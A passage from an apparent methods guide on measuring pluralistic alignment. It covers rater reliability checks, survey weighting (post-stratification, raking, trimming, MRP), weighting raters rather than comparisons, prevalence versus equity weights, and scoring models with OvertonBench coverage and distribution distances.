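Choosing the natural set takes care. Jiang and colleagues started from 37,426 short English queries to a chatbot and had GPT-4o sort them. About 70% allowed more than one good answer, but 58% of those asked for creative writing, where people may differ in taste without any conflict of values. The researchers collected 25 human judgments for each example and found that even on these natural prompts, people often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Some of that disagreement may be between people who found both replies equally good and had to pick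 one.

Researchers should publish the rule they used to choose prompts for the contested set, and should have those prompts rated by people who did not help select them. A prompt that truly splits people 80–20 will appear to split them 65–35 or more evenly in about 9% of pilots with 20 raters. Anyone who keeps the most divided prompts from a small pilot will therefore include some that looked more divided than they are, and needs new raters to measure the true split.

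Researchers can also measure how much disagreement comes from the answers by randomly assigning half of the raters to ordinary candidate sets and half to varied ones, with the same natural prompts. If 5% of raters with ordinary sets and 20% of those with varied sets choose a traditional reply, the ordinary sets missed a preference, and the developer can estimate its size from the difference.

### Whether a rating expresses a preference

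More varied answers make random clicking a bigger problem. A rater with no opinion who clicks at random among four near-copies does little harm, but a random click among four contrasting replies looks like support for a particular set of values.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such empty answers in PRISM, where some people had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them. In one of these, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases looked like preferences formed on the spot. In one, a person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive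 the second.

The 44 cases can't show how common empty answers are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, but they do suggest where empty answers are likely. All 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk were non-attitudes, while none of the four involving contested values were. The researchers identified non-attitudes partly from the content itself, so the classification isn't fully independent of the topic. Still, people plausibly have firmer views on religion than on greetings, which would make a set of contested prompts less vulnerable to empty answers than a natural one.

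Their best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. It comes from a different dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful requests to a chatbot would be, from 0 to 100. Because they rated requests rather than replies, the figure doesn't show how often the favourite reply would change. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half.

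Some of those flips would happen without any improvement in the data, because close decisions flip easily when the panel changes. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts compared with using everyone, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose two annotators rate several requests about drugs. One rates them all at 90, while the other gives 5 to a question about preventing an overdose and 95 to a request for a recipe. The second annotator may well come out as less consistent, despite having read the requests more closely. If so, part of the 13-point gap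 could come from people who condemn whole topics, and removing the "inconsistent" raters would remove the more discerning ones. The repeated scores in PRISM are much better evidence of unreliability, because the content being scored did not change.

### How quality filters can remove a group

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and other traits barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms or PRISM. This is reassuring about large groups, but it is weaker evidence about small groups in PluriHarms, where the analysis covered only 97 people. Filtering out inconsistent people can also remove a viewpoint without removing any demographic group. In PluriHarms, inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a person's average harm rating, so excluding the most inconsistent people mostly excludes the most permissive ones. A developer might welcome stricter raters for a safety test, but relying on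 them would distort a test of what the public thinks.

Other filters are more likely to affect particular groups. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), one dataset maker described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". Community Alignment's auditors judged raters partly on explanations written in English, although most of the raters spoke it as a second language. The project removed more than 350 people for failing several quality checks. Many were probably careless, but an auditor could mistake a careful rater with poor English for a careless one.

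Even a modest difference in failure rates between groups changes the makeup of the sample. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters are over 65, and that 40% of them fail a check, compared with 10% of everyone else. The over-65s fall from 20% of the sample to 14% (12 of 84). Weighting can restore their share, but not whatever was distinctive about the eight who were removed. Researchers should publish how many people each check removed from each group, and give the main results with and without the exclusions.

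Often they can correct for guessing without removing anyone. Suppose that a share g of people guess at random among k replies and everyone else is perfectly consistent. When people answer the same question twice, the share who give the same answer is

R = (1 − g) + g/k, so g = (1 − R)/(1 − 1/k).

If 85% of people repeat their choice among four replies, then the share who are guessing is g = 0.15/0.75 = 20%. Their guesses add 20%/4 = 5 percentage points to each reply's share. If 14% of all choices went to the traditional reply, its share among people with a real preference is (14 − 5)/0.8, or about 11%. Researchers can make this correction separately for each group, so they can keep groups with many guessers in the data. The method overstates guessing if some people have real but wavering preferences, and it fails if guessers favour one position on the screen.

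### Checks to build into the task

Repeated questions make that correction possible. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They also say that judging an individual's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeats, which at those rates means rating about 190 to 400 items. If each person sees 20 prompts, one or two repeats can show how much guessing there is in a group, but they can't justify excluding anyone.

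Some of the repeats should show the replies in reverse order. A person who picks the same reply both times probably prefers it, while one who picks the top reply both times is responding to its position. A related check is to ask people how likely they are to prefer X to Y, and later how likely they are to prefer Y to X. The two answers should add up to about 100%. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) excluded people whose answers added up to more than 110% on any of four pairs, which left 29 of 60 annotators. The remaining annotators expressed stronger preferences. But the check was meant to catch people with a poor grasp of probability, and excluding them also excludes their values. Asking them to choose X or Y instead would have kept them in the study.

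Raters also need a way to decline the choice. "None of these", "no preference" and "not sure" mean different things, so a form should offer all three. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing each annotator's own labels, which would let researchers study ties, where a person has no preference between two replies. If Hindu raters choose "none of these" three times as often as everyone else, the replies probably leave out something they want. Tired raters may use such options to finish faster, so it helps to ask anyone who rejects all the replies to write a few words about what was missing. After the loss prompt, someone might write that the chatbot should first have asked who died, a preference that comparing spiritual and secular replies would not reveal.

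Reasons in the rater's own words are useful for ordinary choices too. They can show whether a person chose a spiritual reply because it reflects their faith or because it was the shortest. Annotators explained 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. Raters should be able to write in the language they think in, and auditors should be able to read it. Writing explanations takes time and tempts people to use a chatbot, so asking for them on a random share of the prompts is enough.

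Researchers need to test translations before the survey starts. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators and dropped prompts that made no sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Researchers can also show the translated replies to native speakers who haven't seen the labels and ask which is more traditional. If the speakers can't tell, or pick the wrong one, the translation has lost the contrast. After the survey, researchers can compare people in two countries who made similar choices on the other prompts. If the two groups still differ sharply on one prompt, its wording is the first thing to check.

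## Weighting the sample to the population

Even a carefully recruited sample has too many of some people and too few of others, which researchers correct with weights. The simplest method is post-stratification. Researchers sort respondents into groups, called cells, whose population shares they know, and give everyone in a cell the weight

w = P / S,

where P is the cell's share of the population and S is its share of the sample.

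Take the Prolific sample of 1,510 people from the comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, which was 36% non-religious, and suppose that the true population figure is the 22% found in the Ipsos sample. Each non-religious person then gets a weight of 0.22/0.36 = 0.61, and each religious person gets 0.78/0.64 = 1.22. If 30% of non-religious people and 70% of religious people prefer answer A, its share is

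- unweighted: 0.36 × 30% + 0.64 × 70% = 55.6%
- weighted: 0.22 × 30% + 0.78 × 70% = 61.2%.

The weights move the result by 5.6 points, which is the 14-point error in the non-religious share times the 40-point difference between the groups.

If software doesn't accept weights, duplicating labels from underrepresented annotators can have the same effect. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split equally between people who are more and less likely to call a tweet offensive. Each tweet had labels from six annotators in the less likely group and three in the more likely group, so they duplicated those three labels. A model trained on the resulting data predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. Training on the unbalanced pool had made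 those predictions worse but hardly affected accuracy on yes-or-no labels, so a test that scores only the majority label could miss the problem. Duplication did not clearly help with hate speech, which was much rarer. It also adds no new annotators, so each tweet has 12 labels from only nine people.

### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate less stable, because it depends more on the few people who count the most. The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Zipf and Valliant (2026), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give the usual formula for the effect of weighting, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

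design effect = 1 + (variance of the weights) / (average weight)².

When the average weight is 1, the design effect equals the average squared weight. In the religion example, it is 0.36 × 0.61² + 0.64 × 1.22², or 1.085 using unrounded weights. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is about 1,390 for the 1,510 respondents.

Pauketat and colleagues weighted their sample by age, sex and ethnicity, which gave a design effect of 1.19 and an effective sample size of 1,269. Most of the loss in effective sample size probably came from weighting Hispanic people, who were 8% of the Prolific sample but 19% of the population. They needed a weight of about 2.4, which alone would produce a design effect of 1.16.

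Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same answer for every question in a survey. It can overstate the loss when the weighting trait predicts the answers. In the religion example, the two groups split 70–30 in opposite directions, so opinions vary less within each group than in the whole population. Weighting the groups to fixed shares removes the error that comes from sampling too many or too few religious people, and the weighted estimate is about 4% less variable than one from a simple random sample of 1,510. Zipf and Valliant give a more extreme example from a sample of mental health organisations, where Kish's formula gives 6.3 and a formula that allows for the link between weights and answers gives 0.7. The 1,390 figure is therefore a cautious default, suitable for prompts on which religion makes little difference.

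### Raking

Post-stratifying on several traits at once requires the population share of every combination, such as young religious women with a degree. Researchers often know only the share for each trait, for example that 40% of adults are young and 70% are religious. Raking adjusts the sample's weights to match one share at a time and repeats until they match all of them.

For example, a sample of 100 people might include 60 who are young and 50 who are religious, with 20 who are both, while the population is 40% young and 70% religious. To match the population on age, the weights of young people are multiplied by 40/60 and those of old people by 60/40. This raises the religious share to 58.3%, so the weights of religious people are then multiplied by 70/58.3 and those of non-religious people by 30/41.7. The religious share now matches the population, but the young share has fallen to 35.2%,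 so the adjustments have to be repeated.

| | Young religious | Young non-religious | Old religious | Old non-religious | Young | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Pass 1, after age | 13.3 | 26.7 | 45 | 15 | 40% | 58.3% |
| Pass 1, after religion | 16 | 19.2 | 54 | 10.8 | 35.2% | 70% |
| Pass 2, after religion | 18.7 | 20.6 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 39.2% | 70% |
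| Final | 19.2 | 20.8 | 50.8 | 9.2 | 40% | 70% |

Dividing each final figure by the original count gives the weights, which range from 0.52 for young non-religious people to 1.69 for old religious people. The design effect is about 1.24, so the 100 respondents give about as much precision as 81 equally weighted ones.

Raking matches the totals but not necessarily the combinations, because it keeps the sample's own relationship between age and religion. Suppose the totals are as before, but 25% of the population is young and religious, not 19.2%. If 80% of young religious people, 20% of young non-religious people, 60% of old religious people and 30% of old non-religious people prefer the spiritual reply to the loss prompt, the true share who prefer it is 54.5%, but raking gives 52.8%. The error arises here because religion affects the preference more among the young. If it made the same difference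 at every age, raking would give the right answer. When researchers know what share of the population has an important combination of traits, they can use that share as a target. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) lists combinations such as education by age and party by ethnicity among the targets for its August 2026 survey.

### KorNAT and the trouble with multiplying weights

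*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well language models reflect South Korean opinion, is one of the few alignment benchmarks to weight its human answers. The researchers surveyed 6,174 people online about 4,000 questions on current social issues and collected an average of 219 answers per question. People aged 60 or over made up 11.5% of respondents but 20.0% of the population, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. The weights also adjusted for sex, education, region and income.

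Their formula multiplies a separate ratio for each trait without repeating the adjustment. The age and sex part is sound because it also corrects for how many people in each age and sex group answered each question. But multiplying in the other ratios can correct twice for the same imbalance, which raking is designed to prevent. If older people are scarce in a sample and tend to have less education, a person who is both older and less educated is weighted up once for age and again for education. In the sample of 100 above, multiplying the ratios only once would produce a population that is 32.5% young and 76.6% religious, missing both targets.

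Weighting hardly changed KorNAT's results. A model's main score is the average share of Koreans who gave the same answer as the model. No model's score moved by more than 0.004, and the order of the seven models stayed the same. Weighting by age may have made little difference because KorNAT collected about 22 answers to each question from every age and sex group. With about ten such groups, people over 60 supplied roughly a fifth of the answers to each question even before weighting.

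Weighting made Koreans appear more united. The highest score any model could reach, the average share of the most popular answer, was 0.421 without weights, 0.422 with weights for age and sex, and 0.450 with all the weights. This may be because under-represented groups agree with the majority more. But very unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size for each question, and in a small sample the top answer's share is more likely to be inflated by chance. A test of pluralism should therefore publish the design effect for each question, so readers can tell a real consensus from a noisy estimate.

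### Trimming the largest weights

Some weights become very large when a sample includes too few people from a group. *Replication* (Tang, Birrell and Lerner, 2022) surveyed 800 people on Mechanical Turk. Only 2% were 65 or over, compared with 20% of Americans. Matching the population's age would give each of these roughly 16 people a weight of 10, so together they would account for a fifth of every result. Weighting on age alone would produce a design effect of 2.65, reducing the effective sample size from 800 to 302.

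Trimming sets a maximum weight. If the limit is 5, the effective sample size rises to about 560, but people over 65 then count for only 11% of the total instead of 20%. Whether trimming reduces the total error depends on how differently older and younger people answer. If 70% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer a reply, trimming moves the estimate from 46% to 43.3%, and the typical error from chance and this bias combined increases from about 2.9 to 3.4 points. If the two groups were only 10 points apart, the error would instead fall to about 2.3 points.

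Pew Research Center trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which affects few people. A low limit on weights is riskier in a test of pluralism because the largest weights belong to people the panel under-represents, who may be the ones whose disagreement the test is supposed to find. Researchers should set the limit before they see the results and report how much trimming changed each group's share. If only 16 people represent all older Americans, recruiting more older people is better than adjusting the limit.

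### Small cells and multilevel regression

Post-stratification breaks down when cells are small. A cell of five people gives a very rough estimate, and an empty cell gives none. As *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) explains, researchers usually respond by merging cells or by using only the separate totals. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, lets cells borrow information from one another instead. It has two steps:

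1. Fit a model that predicts the answer from traits such as age, education and religion, and use it to estimate the average answer in every cell.
2. Average those estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, shows what the first step does in the simplest case. The estimate for cell j is approximately

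(cell average + δ_j × overall average) / (1 + δ_j), where δ_j = σ_j² / (n_j · σ_θ²).

Here n_j is the number of respondents in the cell, σ_j² is the variance of answers within it, and σ_θ² is the variance between cells. A small cell has a large δ, which pulls its estimate towards the overall average. Suppose half of all respondents prefer the spiritual reply, answers within a cell have a variance of 0.25, and cells typically differ from the average by 15 points. If four of the five people in a cell prefer the spiritual reply, δ is 2.2 and the estimate is 59% rather than 80%. If 80 of 100 people prefer it, δ is 0.11 and the estimate is 77%.

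Pulling small groups' estimates towards the average makes them more stable, but it can hide a real minority view. If the five people belong to a small religious community in which 80% want the spiritual reply, the model's estimate for that community will still be close to the national average. Si warns of such over-shrinking and recommends adding information that predicts how cells differ. If the model includes data on how religious each cell is, for example, it can pull a highly religious cell's estimate towards other religious cells instead of the whole population. Anyone who reports an MRP estimate for a small group should also give the number of people behind it and their unadjusted answers.

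MRP and raking can give different estimates from the same survey. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) applies both to a survey that recruited people through Twitter. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. MRP adjusted the figure to 29% for the United States, and raking to 26%. Some raking weights exceeded 30, and the standard error was about 2.1 points for raking and 1.6 for MRP. The raked estimate was therefore about as precise as one from a random sample of 430 women. However, raking also matched the population on combinations of education and decade of marriage, which it had not been set to do, and MRP did not. The paper provides a way to calculate approximate weights for an MRP model, so that researchers can check how well it matches the population on such combinations.

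*Bounding MrP* (2026) notes that the second step of MRP requires the population share of every combination of traits, which a census may not supply for religion or politics. In HUMAINE, the comparison of 28 chatbots, Petrova and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model additive. Each chatbot has an overall score plus separate adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the researchers average each set of adjustments using population shares. This method requires only each trait's population shares, not those of every combination, but it assumes that being older changes a person's taste in chatbots equally whatever their politics. The model also leaves out education, although Prolific members differ from the public in how educated they are.

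MRP also normally requires a separate model for each question, which is a lot of work for a test with 60 prompts. Raking gives each person a single weight for the whole test and is usually the better starting point. MRP is worth the extra effort when the claim concerns small groups.

### Weighting people instead of comparisons

An ordinary poll gets one answer per person to each question, but preference datasets often contain far more comparisons from some people than from others. If researchers pool all the comparisons, the most prolific raters dominate the results, even if the sample of people is representative.

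Suppose 10 people rate 100 pairs each and 90 people rate 10 pairs each. The prolific raters choose the secular reply 80% of the time, and the others choose it 40% of the time. Pooling all 1,900 comparisons gives the secular reply 61% of the vote. Counting each person equally gives it 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%, so the other reply gets the majority.

To count people, first calculate y_i, the share of person i's comparisons that favour the reply. Then

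estimate = Σ w_i · y_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the person's population weight. Giving each comparison a weight of w_i/m_i, where m_i is the number of comparisons that person i made, produces the same result. A person who rated 100 pairs and one who rated 10 then have equal influence if their population weights are equal.

Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* describes dividing each patient's weight by the number of patients in the cluster, so that every cluster counts equally. In preference data, each rater is a cluster. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that the choice matters when the size of a cluster is related to the outcomes within it, which here means that people who rate a lot have different tastes from people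 who rate a little. This seems likely on platforms where some people rate chatbots as a regular source of income. If people's tastes were unrelated to how much they rate, both methods would estimate the same quantity, and counting people equally would only add some noise from those who rated very few pairs.

People could take part in HUMAINE once for each demographic group they belonged to, and again in later rounds. A young Hispanic Democrat could complete the task three times in one round. Petrova and colleagues pooled all the comparisons in a model that adjusted for groups but not for individuals, so people who took part more often had more influence on the leaderboard.

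Counting comparisons makes sense if a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's conversations go well, because heavy users have more conversations and should count more. But the number of pairs a crowdworker rates doesn't indicate how much that person uses chatbots, so the company would still need to weight raters by their actual use.

The simplest safeguard is to give everyone the same number of comparisons. If people skip some prompts, researchers should calculate a separate result for each prompt, counting each person once and recalculating the weights for those who answered. They should then average the results over the prompts. Otherwise, a prompt that older people tend to skip will over-represent younger people's views, even if the full sample has the right mix of ages. One person's ratings are still not independent of each other after weighting, which affects the margin of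 error.

### Whether panel members resemble everyone else in their cell

All these methods assume that the people who answered are like the people in the same cell who didn't. Si expresses the bias that remains after post-stratification when they differ as

Σ P_j · (1 − r_j) · (Y_j,resp − Y_j,non),

where P_j is the population share of cell j, r_j is the proportion of people in the cell who would respond, and the last bracket is the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' average answers. When only 1% of people would respond and they differ from the rest by 10 points in every cell, the bias is 9.9 points.

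Weighting can even make an estimate worse. In the first example, weighting on religion raised answer A from 55.6% to 61.2%. Suppose that only 55% of religious people outside the panel prefer A, a smaller share than inside it. The true figure is then about 49.5%, so the weighted estimate is off by almost 12 points and the unweighted one by 6. The sample had too few religious people, which lowered the estimate, but those it had were too favourable to A, which raised it. Weighting corrected only the first error, which had been partly offsetting the second.

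Researchers tested weighting directly on nine online surveys, which they fielded in 2020 and 2021 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru through a well-regarded regional company. They first compared the results with censuses and official household surveys. For example, 28.2% of Brazilian homes have five rooms, but only 25.1% of the online respondents in Brazil reported five, an error of 3.1 points. The average error was about 8.7 points. The researchers then raked each sample on sex, age, education and region, which reduced the error in some surveys and increased it in others, with no statistically significant effect overall.

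Part of the problem was that the samples lacked some kinds of people. Only 66% of people in the average Latin American country used the internet in 2020, and some of the company's national panels had nobody at the lowest level of education. Weighting can't make up for a group with no members in the sample. In three of the countries, the researchers also chose panel members one by one to match people in the census. This lowered the error on the official survey questions from 8.7 to 7.2 points, but fieldwork took about six weeks instead of one or two. These results show that a Brazilian or Mexican online sample weighted on the standard traits may still not represent the country. The errors are about facts such as housing, though, so they don't measure how wrong the same samples would be about chatbot replies.

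Results from the United States are somewhat better. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested raking and more complex methods on over 30,000 interviews from three opt-in suppliers, comparing the results with 24 benchmarks from government surveys. The best method reduced the average bias from 8.4 points to about 6, so most of it remained. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people improved the best result by only 0.2 points.

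The choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the usual demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias, while no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3. The extra traits helped most on questions closely related to them. Bias on political engagement fell from 22.3 points to 10.6, but bias on personal finance rose slightly. For a test of chatbot replies, finding the few traits that predict people's choices is therefore more useful than using a more advanced method. Demographic weights also did not remove the gap between Prolific and Ipsos in attitudes to AI.

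Weighting can magnify bad data, so researchers should remove fraudulent responses before they calculate weights. If a fake respondent claims to be 70, for example, weighting on age can make that response count ten times. Tang and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk answers on privacy and security with a Pew survey, measuring the gap as roughly the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two samples to match. The gap was 29% for the raw sample. Limiting the sample to people who were under 50 or had some college education, and raking it, lowered the gap only to 28%. When they also removed the 39% of responses that failed a check requiring a written answer, it fell to 17%. On Prolific, where few responses failed the check, raking made no significant difference.

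### Weighting on religion and values

Religion, party and ideology may predict which replies people choose, but Mercer and colleagues note that no US government survey measures them. Petrova and colleagues describe their population weights as census data, but neither the American nor the British census includes questions about politics, so the shares for political groups must have come from elsewhere. A weighted result is hard to check unless the researchers name the source of every population share they weight to.

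Pew Research Center faced this problem with its own randomly recruited panel. In 2018 the panel put the share of Americans with no religious affiliation at about 32%, even after demographic weighting, while better surveys put it at about a quarter. In 2020 Pew began an annual reference survey to provide targets for such traits. Pew contacts a new random sample by post, offers payment, and lets people take part without joining a panel. The survey takes about seven minutes. People can answer on paper or by phone, which brings in more religious and conservative adults. Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports 5,511 respondents, nearly half of whom answered on paper. Other researchers can use the results for free.

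Elsewhere, the World Values Survey or the European Social Survey can serve the same purpose. Researchers would copy a few of the survey's questions word for word into their own test, then rake the sample to match the survey's answers for that country. For instance, someone testing replies about grief might weight on how important religion is in people's lives, which is probably more closely related than age to whether they prefer a spiritual or a secular reply.

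Such targets are estimates. If the non-religious share in the first example were 25% instead of 22%, answer A's share would fall from 61.2% to 60%. That error is small, but the survey may also be several years old, and people may describe themselves as more religious to an interviewer than on a screen. Repeating the analysis with a higher and a lower target is sensible. If the winning model changes, the evidence is not strong enough to name a winner.

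Values can also change during a study, but weighting on a value holds its distribution fixed. Pew therefore asks panel members about their party each summer, at about the same time as the reference survey. It weights later surveys on the summer answer, so newer answers can still vary. A developer who repeats a test every few months could treat religion or ideology the same way. The trait used for weighting must also differ from what the test measures. For example, a test weighted on the importance of religion can still estimate how many people want a spiritual reply, but not how many think religion is important, because the weights already set that number.

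### Prevalence weights and equity weights

So far the purpose of weighting has been to estimate what a population thinks. Some researchers may instead want small groups to count for more than their numbers, so that a model cannot score well by pleasing only the majority. Both can be written as

overall score = Σ v_g · s_g,

where s_g is the model's score for group g and the weights v_g add up to 1. With prevalence weights, v_g is the group's share of the population. With equity weights, v_g is larger than that for small or disadvantaged groups, and in the simplest version every group counts equally. *CRT-Estimands Framework* makes a similar distinction for medical trials, between an average over individuals and an average over clusters, and treats the two as answers to different questions.

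Suppose one group makes up 90% of the population and another 10%. Model X gives 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority the kind of reply they want. Model Y does so for 74% of the majority and 60% of the minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Prevalence weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 30% | 75.0% | 55% |
| Model Y | 74% | 60% | 72.6% | 67% |

Prevalence weights are useful because the weighted score estimates how likely a model is to satisfy a randomly chosen user, and that likelihood is higher for model X. Claims such as "75% of adults get the reply they want" require these weights, as does any test of distributional pluralism. Prevalence weights also don't depend on how finely researchers divide people. With equal weights, splitting the minority into two groups of 5% would raise its combined influence from a half to two-thirds and lower model X's score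 from 55% to 47% without changing anyone's experience.

Equity weights are useful because prevalence weights can make a serious failure almost invisible. Doubling the minority's satisfaction from 30% to 60% adds only 3 points to a prevalence-weighted score, and for a group that is 1% of the population it would add 0.3. A developer working to improve that score has little reason to help such groups. Overton pluralism also lends some support to equity weights, since its criterion is whether a model includes a reasonable view, not how many people hold it. But equal weights make each member of the minority count nine times as much as each member of the majority, so choosing them is a judgment about fairness.

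Prevalence weights are the better default, because readers will assume that an overall score describes the population. Researchers who use equity weights should say so beside the score, fix the groups and their weights before seeing any results, and report the prevalence-weighted score too. With either method, researchers should still weight respondents within each group to match that group's population. If most of the Muslims in a sample are young graduates, counting Muslims more heavily will mainly give more weight to young graduates.

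The choice of weights also affects whom to recruit. If the sample mirrors the 90–10 population, weighting the two groups equally gives a design effect of 2.8. If the sample contains equal numbers from both groups, the design effect is 1 with equal weights and 1.6 with prevalence weights. Pew Research Center similarly oversamples Asian Americans and then weights them back to their share of the population.

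## Scoring a model group by group, with its uncertainty

Each kind of pluralism needs its own score. For Overton pluralism, the score is the share of people's views that a model covers. For steerable pluralism, it is how far the model moves towards a group's real answers when told to represent that group. For distributional pluralism, it is the distance between the model's answer frequencies and the population's. All three scores are estimated from samples of people, so each needs a margin of error.

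### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani define two scores for a model that is supposed to present a range of views:

coverage = supported views that the model presents / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model presents / all views that the model presents.

A supported view is one that people in the reference population hold or regard as defensible. Coverage is the share of supported views that a model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that are supported. For example, suppose residents hold three positions on car-free streets. If a model presents two of them, broad expansion and expansion with exemptions, plus a ban on all private cars that no resident supports, its coverage and validity are both 2/3. A model can inflate its coverage by listing many positions. If it lists 20, it will probably include all three supported ones, but its validity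 will then be only 3/20.

Deciding whether a reply really presents a view is harder. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives models credit for mentioning the values on each side of a medical dilemma. The models averaged 0.86, but only 0.61 on a measure of how evenly they covered the sides. A stricter method is to ask the people who hold a view whether the reply represents it.

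### How OvertonBench builds its score

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took the stricter approach. Its test, OvertonBench, first appeared in December 2025. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 from PRISM, such as "Is piracy theft?" For each one, they wrote a short answer, rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten answers by other people.

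The researchers turned these judgments into a score in three steps:

1. They grouped people who had voted alike, and treated each cluster as one viewpoint. The political questions produced 9.6 clusters on average and the PRISM questions 7.1.
2. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its cluster gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means "mostly represented".
3. They calculated the share of viewpoints covered on each question, then averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people in its cluster.

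Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3). A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. The eight models combined would score 0.69, if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of them covered it. In the weighted version, a model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.53. The ranking also depended on the questions: DeepSeek V3 came first on the PRISM questions and last on the political ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini came seventh on the PRISM questions and first on the political ones. The method matters more than the ranking, because all eight models are now old.

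The clusters are the method's weak point. Only about 60 people answered each question, so a cluster had six to nine members on average, and some had one. The published scores for the question on transgender rights imply three clusters of 47, 10 and 1 people. In the unweighted score, satisfying that one person counts as much as satisfying the 47, and it is easier because a single rating of 4 is enough. In a large cluster, if 60% of people give a reply 5 and 40% give it 2, the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missed, although most of its holders feel fully represented. This may be one reason why the models so often seemed to miss the largest viewpoint. OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity, so adding fringe views doesn't directly lower a model's score.

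Repeating the human study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes a high correlation easy to get. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in the predictions and seventh in the human ratings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a model as judge on the same benchmark and also changed the judge's prompt, so its scores are not comparable with the human ones.

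### Distance between two sets of answers

Researchers usually compare answer frequencies with one of two measures. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of people and of model answers that choose y. It equals the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match, so it runs from 0 to 1.

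Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ · Σ Q(y) · ln(Q(y)/M(y)).

Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some papers report its square root instead, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it uses.

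A model can be a small distance from people's answers and still fail seriously. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A model that splits 60/30/10 is also at distance 0.1, but it keeps all three answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguishes the two models, with 0.040 for the first and 0.007 for the second. But a model that splits 42/36/22 scores 0.041 without dropping any answer, so a score of 0.040 alone doesn't show that an answer is missing. Researchers should also list the answers that a fair number of people chose and the model almost never gives.

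Both measures also ignore the order of the answers. If everyone in a group strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a total variation distance of 1. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses earth mover's distance, which also accounts for how many steps apart the answers are on the scale. On a five-point scale, the distance is one step for the first model and four for the second.

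The choice of measure can change which model scores best. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts and got markedly different rankings from Jensen-Shannon divergence and a score based on chi-square. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models came close to people's average answers but matched the full distribution worse than a simple baseline. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

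### Errors that cancel between groups

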